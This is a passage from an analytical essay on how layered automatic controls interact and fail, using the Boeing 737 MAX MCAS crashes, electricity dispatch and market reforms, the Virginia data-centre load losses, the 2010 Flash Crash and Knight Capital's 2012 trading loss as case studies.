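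| Time | What moved the stabiliser | Position afterwards | Co-pilot's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS, for 8 s | 3.4 | |
| 8 s | Co-pilot, for 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 15 s | MCAS, for 3 s, then co-pilot, for 1 s | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 19 s | Co-pilot, for 4 s | 3.4 | |
| 27 s | MCAS, for 8 s | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 36 s | Co-pilot, for 2 s | 1.3 | |
| 43 s | MCAS, for 4 s | 0.3 | 42 kg |
| 46 s | Co-pilot, for 2 s | not given | |
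| 53 s | MCAS, until the recording ended a second later | | |

None of these commands exceeded 2.5 degrees. Together, the first four lowered the stabiliser by about 5.7 degrees, and the co-pilot restored about 0.6.

The aircraft began to descend rapidly when the stabiliser trim reached about 1.5 units. The further the stabiliser is from its trimmed position, the harder a pilot has to pull to hold the nose up with the elevators. The co-pilot pulled with a force of up to 47 kg, when regulations allow a design to require no more than 34 kg for a short time, and the aircraft still descended. In the first section's example, a supervisor could rescue the plant only while the error was small enough for the actuators to correct. Here MCAS increased the error until the elevators could no longer correct it.

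### The crew as the safeguard

Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only 0.81 degrees. It expected them to hold the nose up with the column and then trim away the force. They could also use the cutout switches, but would not need to. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because the crew would trim out each command.

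The assumption about reaction speed was roughly right. On Flight 610 and on the same aircraft's previous flight, the pilots reacted within two or three seconds, but by pulling on the column. When MCAS first activated on Flight 610, it ran for ten seconds before the captain used the trim switch.

Working out the cause took much longer. The crew of the previous flight, which had the same faulty sensor, used the cutout switches only after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations. That delay was more than 70 times the assumed reaction time, even though an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had helped by pointing out that the aircraft was diving.

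The fault was hard to recognise. The false reading also set off the stall warning, which shook the captain's column for almost all of Flight 610, and the noise may have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning. The displays showed conflicting airspeeds and altitudes, so the crew turned to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. One of its steps requires the aircraft to be trimmed and stable, which MCAS prevented. A runaway stabiliser normally moves continuously, but this one kept stopping and starting.

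The pilots also lacked information that Boeing could have provided. Boeing had proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. A message warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have been standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. At one point the crew extended the flaps for more than two minutes, which kept MCAS off. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again, and they could not have learned why from their manuals.

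After this crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for uncommanded trim but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The crew of Flight 302 used the correct cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but did not undo the stabiliser movement it had already caused. They then had to move the stabiliser back with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

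### How much the crews and mechanics contributed

Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS and the faulty sensor data. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the board said a crew that managed the event properly under existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA.

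KNKT criticises the airline and its contractors as well as Boeing. A repair company had most likely miscalibrated the sensor, and the investigators could not establish whether the engineer who fitted it had tested it properly. The captain of the previous flight did not record the stall warning or the use of the cutout switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them. Flight 610's co-pilot could not recall the steps that pilots are supposed to memorise for unreliable airspeed, and was slow to find the checklist. The contributing factors reproduced by BAAA, an air accident archive, include weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in training.

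After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from the aircraft's previous flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could diagnose and correct the fault. That crew's one success was weak evidence, particularly because a third pilot had helped them, and the next crew, on the flight that crashed, had failed.

A designer who relies on pilots as a safeguard needs to know how often ordinary crews will succeed. Only one of these three crews did, though the NTSB may be right that Flight 302's crew could have recovered. The NTSB itself made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019 because it was concerned about how manufacturers and regulators assess the safety of new designs. Better training and maintenance might have prevented either crash, but later crews would still have been flying the same design.

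### The corrections as design rules

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The aircraft still has MCAS, which can move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, as before. The corrections amount to four rules.

| Rule | How the MAX applies it | What the rule controls |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two sensors | MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Whether MCAS acts on a false reading |
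| Allow one activation per event | The measured angle of attack must fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again | The total size of its actions |
| Stop while the pilot can still control pitch | MCAS shuts down if the stabiliser moves too far from where it was at the first activation | The control authority left to the pilot |
| Do not depend on quick reactions | No foreseeable stabiliser failure may require a prompt response from the crew | The time the pilot has to act |

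Flight 610's sensors differed by 21 degrees, so the comparison would have disabled MCAS. The threshold is a compromise, because the sensors sit on opposite sides of the fuselage and normally differ a little. If a computer detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS continues to use the other. A second fault on the same flight could then trigger MCAS wrongly, but the FAA considers this extremely improbable. Even then, MCAS could make only one command.

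Pressing the trim switch now pauses MCAS without resetting it. Any movement that follows counts towards the same 2.5 degrees, so the limit now applies to the whole event instead of to each command. A sensor stuck at a high reading can't start a second event, because its reading never falls.

A reading that rose and fell could still cause several events, and their effects could add up. The limit on the stabiliser's position covers that case. Boeing based the limit on how much elevator movement the pilot needs to keep the aircraft level with the column alone. The limit's starting position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of flying by hand with the angle of attack below the threshold. Small movements could still add up over a long flight, but slowly enough for the crew to trim them out.

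The fourth rule applies to more than MCAS. While reviewing the stabiliser system, Boeing and the FAA found a rare computer fault that could also move the stabiliser wrongly and would have required prompt action by the pilots. Boeing made the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands instead of relying on a new checklist. They now block faulty commands once the disagreement adds up to one second. At MCAS's speed, the stabiliser moves about a quarter of a degree in that time.

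## Electricity dispatch: how markets and faster computers merge the layers

Dispatch is the job of deciding how much each power station should produce. It sits above the automatic frequency control that acted in Britain in 2019. For a long time, most grids planned dispatch in blocks of an hour or half an hour, but many markets now use blocks of fifteen or even five minutes. Markets change generators' output in steps, and when hundreds of generators step at the same moment, the grid's frequency jumps. Some engineers want controllers to dispatch continuously, which would merge this layer with the faster ones below it.

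### From hours to minutes

In a day-ahead market, buyers and sellers bid for each block of time in the following day, and an auction sets the prices and schedules. Europe's day-ahead market used hourly blocks until a reform replaced them with quarter-hour blocks for deliveries from 1 October 2025. Germany had held quarter-hour auctions for later corrections since 2014, but traders used them for much less electricity, as Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues explain in *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations in the European Power Grid* (2026). In most of the United States, a real-time market sets new prices every five minutes, as Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter noted in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011).

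Australia's main market has dispatched generators every five minutes since 1998, but until October 2021 it paid them the average price over each half-hour. Suppose a shortage pushed the price to A$12,000 per megawatt-hour for five minutes, after which it fell to A$60 for the other 25. The average was

(12,000 + 5 × 60) / 6 = A$2,050

A generator that started after the shortage had ended earned A$2,050 for power worth A$60 at the time, while a battery that responded immediately earned about a sixth of what its power was worth. Australia now pays for the power supplied in each five-minute interval at that interval's price, so payment and dispatch use the same intervals.

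### A slow layer that disturbs a fast one

Demand changes smoothly, but a generator that has sold a fixed amount for each block changes its output at the boundary between blocks. Suppose demand rises steadily by r megawatts per hour and the market schedules average demand for each block of T hours. Just after a boundary, generation exceeds demand by

ΔP = rT / 2

and just before the next boundary it falls short by the same amount. If demand rises by 8,000 MW per hour, hourly blocks produce a surplus of 4,000 MW at the start of each hour. Quarter-hour blocks produce only 1,000 MW, but four times as often. Real generators take some minutes to change their output, which softens the step.

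These jumps are called deterministic frequency deviations because they recur at predictable times. The frequency typically jumps up in the morning, when demand is rising, and down in the evening, according to *Exploring deterministic frequency deviations with explainable AI* (2021). The jumps matter more in continental Europe than in Great Britain. *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI* (2021) finds that the largest deviation of an hour usually falls in its first five minutes in continental Europe, while large deviations in Great Britain are spread across the hour.

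Droop control responds to a frequency deviation in the same way whether the cause is a market boundary or a lost power station. ENTSO-E considers deviations of up to 75 millihertz (mHz, thousandths of a hertz) acceptable. At that size, a 500 MW generator with a droop of 4% changes its output by about 19 MW, which uses up some of the response the grid might need in an emergency. In January 2019, a deviation at a market boundary coincided with a technical error in Europe's load-frequency control, and about 1.5 GW of customers' demand had to be cut.

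To measure the effect of the 2025 reform, Böttcher and colleagues compared second-by-second frequency readings from the last three months of 2024 and 2025.

| October to December | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent 75 mHz or more above 50 Hz | 2.23 h | 0.61 h | −73% |
| Time spent 75 mHz or more below 50 Hz | 3.49 h | 1.70 h | −51% |
| Hours with a deviation above 75 mHz | 458 | 288 | −37% |
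| Hours with a deviation above 100 mHz | 62 | 39 | −37% |
| Energy of the hourly pattern (90th percentile) | 352 mHz² | 185 mHz² | −47% |
| Energy of the quarter-hourly pattern (90th percentile) | 359 mHz² | 467 mHz² | +30% |

The last two rows fit the simple formula, since the hourly pattern shrank and the quarter-hourly pattern grew. The reform probably caused much of the improvement, because the three months just before it were unusually bad, with nearly eight hours beyond 75 mHz. But the comparison covers only one quarter of each year, and the frequency improved by a similar amount between 2017 and 2018 without such a reform.

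Some of the old pattern remains. Many conventional plants still sell blocks that begin and end on the hour, because starting up for only fifteen minutes is expensive. There is also still a sharp dip at 22:00, when stricter night-time noise limits begin in Germany and some wind turbines probably have to slow down.

Shorter blocks also narrow the gap between the layers. On some grids secondary control takes up to 15 minutes, so a new schedule can now arrive before secondary control has finished correcting for the last one. By the rule of thumb that each layer should be five to ten times faster than the one above it, secondary control should settle in one and a half to three minutes for a 15-minute market, and within a minute for a five-minute market. Böttcher and colleagues cite a proposal for five-minute trading in Europe, which would reduce the imbalances further but make trading more complicated.

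### Frequency as a price

Dispatch and droop control look like different jobs, one about money and the other about physics. Under one assumption they solve the same problem. Suppose that producing p megawatts above its scheduled output costs generator i an extra R_i p_i²/2 per hour. The cheapest way to cover a shortfall D is to

minimise Σ R_i p_i² / 2, subject to Σ p_i = D

At the minimum, one more megawatt must cost the same from every generator. Otherwise it would pay to move a megawatt from a dearer one to a cheaper one. So

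R_i p_i = λ for every i

where λ is the marginal cost, which is also the price that would lead each generator to choose its share voluntarily. Under droop control, a generator's extra output is inversely proportional to its droop setting. If the owners set every droop in proportion to R_i, then

p_i = k(50 − f) / R_i

This is the least-cost rule, with λ = k(50 − f). The drop in frequency acts as a price, and it reaches every generator without an auction or a message.

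For example, suppose two generators must cover a shortfall of 60 MW, with R₁ = £0.50 and R₂ = £1 per megawatt-hour for each extra megawatt, and k = £100 per megawatt-hour for each hertz. Since R₂ is twice R₁, the first generator supplies 40 MW and the second 20 MW. Both have a marginal cost of £20 per megawatt-hour, and the frequency settles 0.2 Hz low. The extra cost is £600 an hour, compared with £675 if they shared the shortfall equally and £900 if the first generator covered it alone.

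Leaving the original cost out of the formula is reasonable if the last dispatch was already the cheapest, because then all the generators that can still adjust their output start from the same marginal cost. The other conditions are harder to meet. Owners usually give every machine a similar percentage droop, so a generator's share depends on its size rather than its cost. The formula also ignores generator and power line limits and the cost of starting a plant. Someone or something still has to plan ahead, because plants can be slow to start. The gas-fired plant that Spain needed in April 2025 would have taken an hour and a half.

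Once secondary control returns the frequency to 50 Hz, the frequency no longer indicates a price, so the generators need another way to compare their costs.

### Joining dispatch to frequency control

Na Li, Changhong Zhao and Lijun Chen addressed this by working out which optimisation problem conventional automatic generation control was solving. They then modified the controller slightly so that it would also bring the generators to the least-cost split. Florian Dörfler, John Simpson-Porco and Francesco Bullo studied microgrids, which are small grids that can run on their own. They proved that the least-cost dispatches are the same as the resting states that droop control can reach. In one of their designs, neighbouring generators exchange messages and adjust until their marginal costs are equal and the frequency is back at its target, so no central dispatcher has to send a schedule.

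A more general method is online feedback optimisation, which uses the kind of outer loop that Hauswirth and colleagues studied. A conventional dispatcher calculates the best outputs from a model and a forecast, while a feedback optimiser approaches them in small steps. For the two generators above, one such rule moves output from the dearer generator to the cheaper one in proportion to the difference in marginal cost:

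Δp₁ = α(R₂p₂ − R₁p₁), with Δp₂ = −Δp₁

If both generators start at 30 MW, their marginal costs are £15 and £30. With α = 0.2, the first step moves 3 MW, the second 2.1 MW and the third about 1.5 MW, and the outputs approach 40 MW and 20 MW. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 1.5α, or 0.7 here. If α were 1.4, the multiplier would be −1.1 and the outputs would swing further from the optimum with each step. The calculation assumes that the generators finish moving before the next measurement, so slow generators need a slower optimiser.

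Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Swiss utility AEW Energie have run a feedback optimiser on a working distribution grid, where it adjusts reactive power. This is a useful but low-stakes test, because the controller adjusts a secondary quantity on a local network and does not manage the national balance of power.

The layers can be made faster without being abolished. In the talk *Hierarchical Power System Control using Fast Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), Simpson-Porco explained that the old frequency loops are slow because large turbines are slow, because engineers rightly put robustness before performance, and because a grid with plenty of inertia didn't need anything faster. Batteries and other equipment connected through power electronics can respond in about 0.2 seconds. The proposed design divides a grid into small areas, each with a controller that estimates the local imbalance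 and sends new setpoints to nearby equipment. A central controller acts only when an area runs out of reserves. In simulations, this restored the frequency much faster than conventional control did. Simpson-Porco also warned about communication delays and left open where all the fast reserves would come from.

*A Two-Layer HiMPC Planning Framework for High-Renewable Grids* (2025) couples a scheduler that runs every 15 minutes to a frequency controller that runs every second. Software between them turns each stepped schedule into a smooth path, which in the model removes the cause of deterministic frequency deviations. In a one-year simulation of a German grid in 2045, cut off from its neighbours, the frequency stayed within 2 mHz of its target for 99.9% of hours. The model ignores losses and bottlenecks inside each of its four zones, and the paper does not prove stability. According to the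 paper, a grid with little inertia would also need a controller several times faster. The result is therefore stronger evidence for smoothing the handover between layers than for the specific figures.

### When prices make demand unstable

Another way to join the layers is to pass the wholesale price straight to customers and let them adjust their use. Economists have long recommended this because it cuts demand when power is scarce. But it creates a feedback loop, and Roozbehani and colleagues worked out when the loop is stable.

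In their basic model, the grid operator knows what generators charge but not how customers will react. It assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the marginal cost of supplying it. Customers see the price and change their consumption, which determines the next price:

λ_next = c′(d(λ))

Here d(λ) is demand at price λ, and c′ is the marginal cost of supplying that demand. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the same for generators. Ignoring signs, the market is stable if

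elasticity of demand / elasticity of supply < 1 at every price

Suppose the normal price is £50 and marginal cost rises in proportion to output, so the elasticity of supply is 1. A disturbance raises the price to £55. The table shows how the price then moves for constant demand elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5.

| Interval | Price, elasticity 0.5 | Price, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £55.0 | £55.0 |
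| 1 | £47.7 | £43.3 |
| 2 | £51.2 | £62.0 |
| 3 | £49.4 | £36.2 |
| 4 | £50.3 | £81.0 |
| 5 | £49.9 | £24.2 |

In the second market, customers respond to the £81 price by cutting consumption to less than half of normal. The price then falls to £24, and they want almost three times the normal amount. These swings take less than half an hour in a five-minute market. They would take five hours in an hourly market with the same elasticities, which is long enough for somebody to suspend the market. Shortening the interval helps only if customers also react less within each interval.

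The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio reaches 2 at some prices, but the market is still stable because part of its demand doesn't respond to the price. For the same reason, real-time pricing is fairly safe while few customers have it. If a fifth of demand had an elasticity of 1.5 and the rest had none, the overall elasticity near the normal price would be only 0.3.

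Supply can become more sensitive to disturbances before the ratio reaches 1. The model's upper bound on how far they move supply is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the largest value of the ratio, so the bound is five times as high at 0.9 as at 0.5. Better forecasting from past demand gave limited help. In simulations, it could settle small disturbances at ratios up to about 3, but above 1.05 it no longer stabilised the market from every starting point.

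This is all theoretical, and few people would adjust their electricity use every five minutes. But batteries and car chargers can, and if many of them follow the same price, demand becomes far more elastic. Supply becomes less elastic when most plants are near their maximum output, which is also the time of day when prices matter most. The instability arises because the operator has to guess how customers will respond. If customers submitted bids, as generators do, the operator could solve for price and demand together. Roozbehani and colleagues don't rule out showing customers real-time prices. The result is a much stronger argument against connecting two layers through a price alone than against optimising them jointly.

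### Losing the time to check

A slow schedule gives people time to find mistakes in it. Europe's day-ahead auction closes at noon, so grid operators have the afternoon and night to check the result against the capacity of their lines. A five-minute market leaves almost no time, and may issue a new schedule before the grid's security software has checked the last one. A continuous optimiser produces no plan to check in advance. People can still check the costs, limits and step sizes it uses, but an error in these settings affects every decision until someone notices it.

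The frequency may not show that a cost figure is wrong. In the two-generator example, if someone enters R₂ as £0.10 instead of £1, the controller takes 10 MW from the first generator and 50 MW from the second, and the true extra cost rises from £600 to £1,275 an hour. But the frequency settles only 0.05 Hz low instead of 0.2 Hz, so an operator watching it would think the system had improved. Somebody has to compare the cost figures in the controller with the generators' actual bills to catch the mistake, and that work is slow and easy to postpone.

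This is a reason to keep a separate check, though not necessarily to keep dispatch slow. The operator could have a second program test each setpoint against independent limits, or limit how far the optimiser can depart from a plan that people have reviewed. Neither safeguard covers equipment that the operator doesn't control.

### Fast loops that belong to someone else: Virginia, 10 July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device on a 230 kV line in Virginia failed and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids, describes what followed in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

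Relays disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds. Automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it, as British equipment did successfully in 2019, but this fault was permanent. The equipment at each end of the line tried three times, mostly at different moments, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each time, voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds. The protection on the line worked correctly throughout.

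Nearby data centres have batteries that take over the instant the voltage dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and typically, after three within a minute, they switch to their backup supply and stay on it until a person reconnects them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and stayed off for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, none of which the utility had disconnected.

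Each automatic system was sensible on its own: reconnecting a line usually restores it after a lightning strike, and repeated dips give a data centre's owner reason to doubt the grid supply. The trouble arose because the two systems interacted and many owners had chosen similar settings. According to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), the loss was spread over about 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations, with no more than 85 MW lost at any one connection, so a dispatcher looking at a single customer would have seen little to worry about.

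The grid handled the loss easily. Frequency rose from 60 Hz, the American standard, to 60.047 Hz and recovered in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors. In a similar event in February 2025, another 1,500 MW of demand disconnected. On the morning of 22 July 2026, a line failure in Northern Virginia led data centres to drop 2,970 MW. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect, much as rising voltage had disconnected one Spanish solar plant after another. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, its total demand fell by about 3,800 MW. Its control room cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, but dispatch could not have acted fast enough to prevent the loss.

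NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted these losses. It issued recommendations in September 2025, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers. On 4 May 2026 it followed with a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven "essential actions". They include collecting data centres' protection settings, simulating their combined disconnection, testing new sites before they open, and setting up direct communication with their operators. Grid companies had to report on their progress but faced no penalty if they took none of the actions. Direct communication will help with planned changes and reconnection, but it can do little during the event itself, because NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026)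 describes load losses that happen in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. The proposed standards apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, and PJM submitted its own separately (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The 2024 loss averaged only about 25 MW per connection, so what the standards cover will depend partly on whether a site with several connections counts as one load.

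PJM expects this first set to leave out the most important requirement, that data centres stay connected through a brief dip in voltage. NERC should add that in 2027. Until then, grid dispatchers depend on settings that their customers chose to protect their own computers.

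## Share trading: the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On a stock exchange, computers place and cancel orders in microseconds, and the price can change with every trade, whereas even the quickest electricity markets set a new price only every five minutes. Slower layers of control sit above the trading computers, as on a power grid, but in the United States they failed to contain a fast loop in 2010 and again in 2012.

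| Layer | What it does | How fast | Does a person decide at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order placement | Sends, changes and cancels orders | Microseconds to milliseconds | No |
| Execution program | Splits a large sale or purchase into small orders | Minutes to hours | Only when choosing the program |
| A firm's risk limits | Block orders that are too large or too risky | Immediate if automatic, minutes if someone has to watch a screen | Depends on the firm |
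| Exchange halts | Stop trading in one product or in the whole market | Seconds to the rest of the day | Usually not |
| Regulation | Sets rules for the limits and halts | Months to years | Yes |

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it held. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and is traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Staff at two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the sale and published a joint report that autumn. Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues'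 *The Flash Crash* quote the report at length.

The company used a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

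The program's target depended on trading volume, to which its own sales contributed. Suppose that other traders exchange B contracts a minute, and that whoever buys from the program resells, so that each contract changes hands k more times within the next minute. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

V_next = B + 0.09(1 + k)V

With no resale, volume settles at 1.1B. With five resales it settles at 2.2B, and the program sells twice as fast. With eleven or more resales, 0.09(1 + k) is greater than 1, so volume and sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

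Much of the real volume came from traders reselling contracts they had bought. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell constantly while holding very little, bought some of the first contracts and accumulated about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these while trading nearly 140,000 contracts. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

Meanwhile, buyers were disappearing. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) gives the total number of contracts that traders were offering to buy across all prices. Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, notes that orders close to the current price stayed steady for most of the day. Anyone watching only those orders and the trading volume would have thought the market was healthy.

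| Time | Event | Outstanding offers to buy E-minis |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Market opens | About 100,000 contracts |
| Mid-afternoon | The sale begins at 2:32 | Under 50,000 |
| 2:40 | The steep fall is about to start | 15,000 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds | About 1,000 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises | |
| 2:51 | The program completes its sale | |
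| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its price before the fall | |

The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause. The pause began when CME's computers detected that the next trades could push the price more than six index points further. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then restarted trading with an auction. Computers had time to send new buy orders during the five seconds, but people had almost no time to act.

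The pause applied only to futures. Individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) kept falling after 2:45. Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

The firms that had stopped buying told Berman's team that their systems had reached limits on losses or positions, and that they could not tell whether the prices were real or a data error. Many had their own automatic pauses, but these began at different times. Each pause protected one firm but removed its offers from the market, much as relays on small British generators protected local networks in 2019 but worsened the national power shortage.

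### Disagreement about the cause

The official account was controversial from the start. CME contested it, according to Fortune (2016), and the timing of the sale is hard to reconcile with it. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and the other 40,000 or so in less than six minutes after it, while the price was rising. On average, it sold nearly three times as fast during the recovery as before the pause. The sale could still have started the crash, but only because there were so few buyers at the time.

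Kirilenko and colleagues explain why high-frequency traders could not fill the gap. They identified 16 such accounts from records of every E-mini trade over four days, and together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day, held at most 1,500. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought before the pause. The relationship between price changes and the high-frequency traders' holdings was statistically the same during the crash as on the three previous days. These traders were working normally and following their usual strategy, which could not absorb a sale of that size.

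Another explanation concerns the links between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares in its index, traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares, which gives a large seller access to buyers in both markets. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same or equivalent products diverged between exchanges seconds before the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen describe the evidence as suggestive in the underlying study, *The Flash Crash*. The divergence could also have been an early symptom of the same shortage of buyers, so this account adds to the official one more than it contradicts it.

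In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Under a court order described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to the imbalance of orders that day. His fake orders made up 20 to 29% of all offers to sell E-minis before his program cancelled them at 2:40.

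Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubt that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. They examined the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and found that imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao's orders were, had almost no effect on later prices. They think the large sale in an already nervous market is enough to explain the crash. Sarao's admission proves that he spoofed, but the order book is better evidence of what caused the crash.

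The reason the fall ended is less certain. The regulators credit the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those reports as late, and prices recovered just afterwards. They tentatively suggest that the labels may have restored traders' confidence. But most of the firms Berman's team interviewed took prices directly from the exchanges and did not rely on the delayed public feed. The pause is more likely to have ended the fall, though the two events came too close together to separate their effects.

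### Knight Capital: a limit connected to nothing

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router took each customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent order was complete. A function called Power Peg had once done this job, using a counter to determine when to stop. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg would still stop if someone switched it on.

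In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the software flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring a check.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. The eighth server then began processing orders with the old function. It sent child orders continuously, because the counter that should have stopped it was gone. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

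The trades were small, averaging about 100 shares. Like Boeing's original limit on MCAS, Knight's checks on individual orders did not limit the total. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

Knight did have a limit that could have stopped the trading. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a maximum position of $2 million. At the average rate,

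$6.65 billion / 45 minutes ≈ $148 million per minute

so the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. It depended on someone watching a screen that showed the positions but not the limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

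The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The team would have done better to disconnect the router first, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect it. The router normally handled only about 1% of American share trading, so shutting it down by mistake would have been tolerable.

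Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss was

$460 million / 45 ≈ $10.2 million per minute

An automatic stop after one minute would therefore have saved about $450 million, or 98% of the loss. The true figure could differ because the loss did not build up evenly. Knight's own orders moved prices against it, by more than 10% in some shares, so a small position would have been cheaper to sell than a large one. If the cost per share rose in proportion to the position, the loss would grow with the square of the time, and the first minute would have cost only about $230,000. But trading may have been fastest just after the opening, which would make the first minute's loss larger. The stop would have kept the firm out of danger unless a very large part of the loss occurred in that minute.

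The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, which merged with another firm in 2013. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC had adopted the rule six months after the Flash Crash. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and judged them adequate, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. After losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, Knight had fixed only that particular mistake.

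### Delay written into the rules

Unlike a grid, a market has no physical inertia to slow a fall. The nearest equivalent is its stock of waiting buy orders. When there are many, the market can absorb a large sale with little change in price. A sale of 1,000 E-minis would have used up 1% of the waiting buy orders on the morning of 6 May, and nearly all of them at 2:45:28 p.m. But traders can cancel their orders in milliseconds, and a rapid fall gives them a reason to, whereas a generator's owner cannot withdraw the energy in a turning rotor when the frequency falls.

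Any dependable delay in a market therefore has to come from rules. Exchanges have an advantage over grids and aircraft because they can stop for a while. American markets now use several kinds of delay.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order breaks a firm's preset limit | The order never reaches the exchange |
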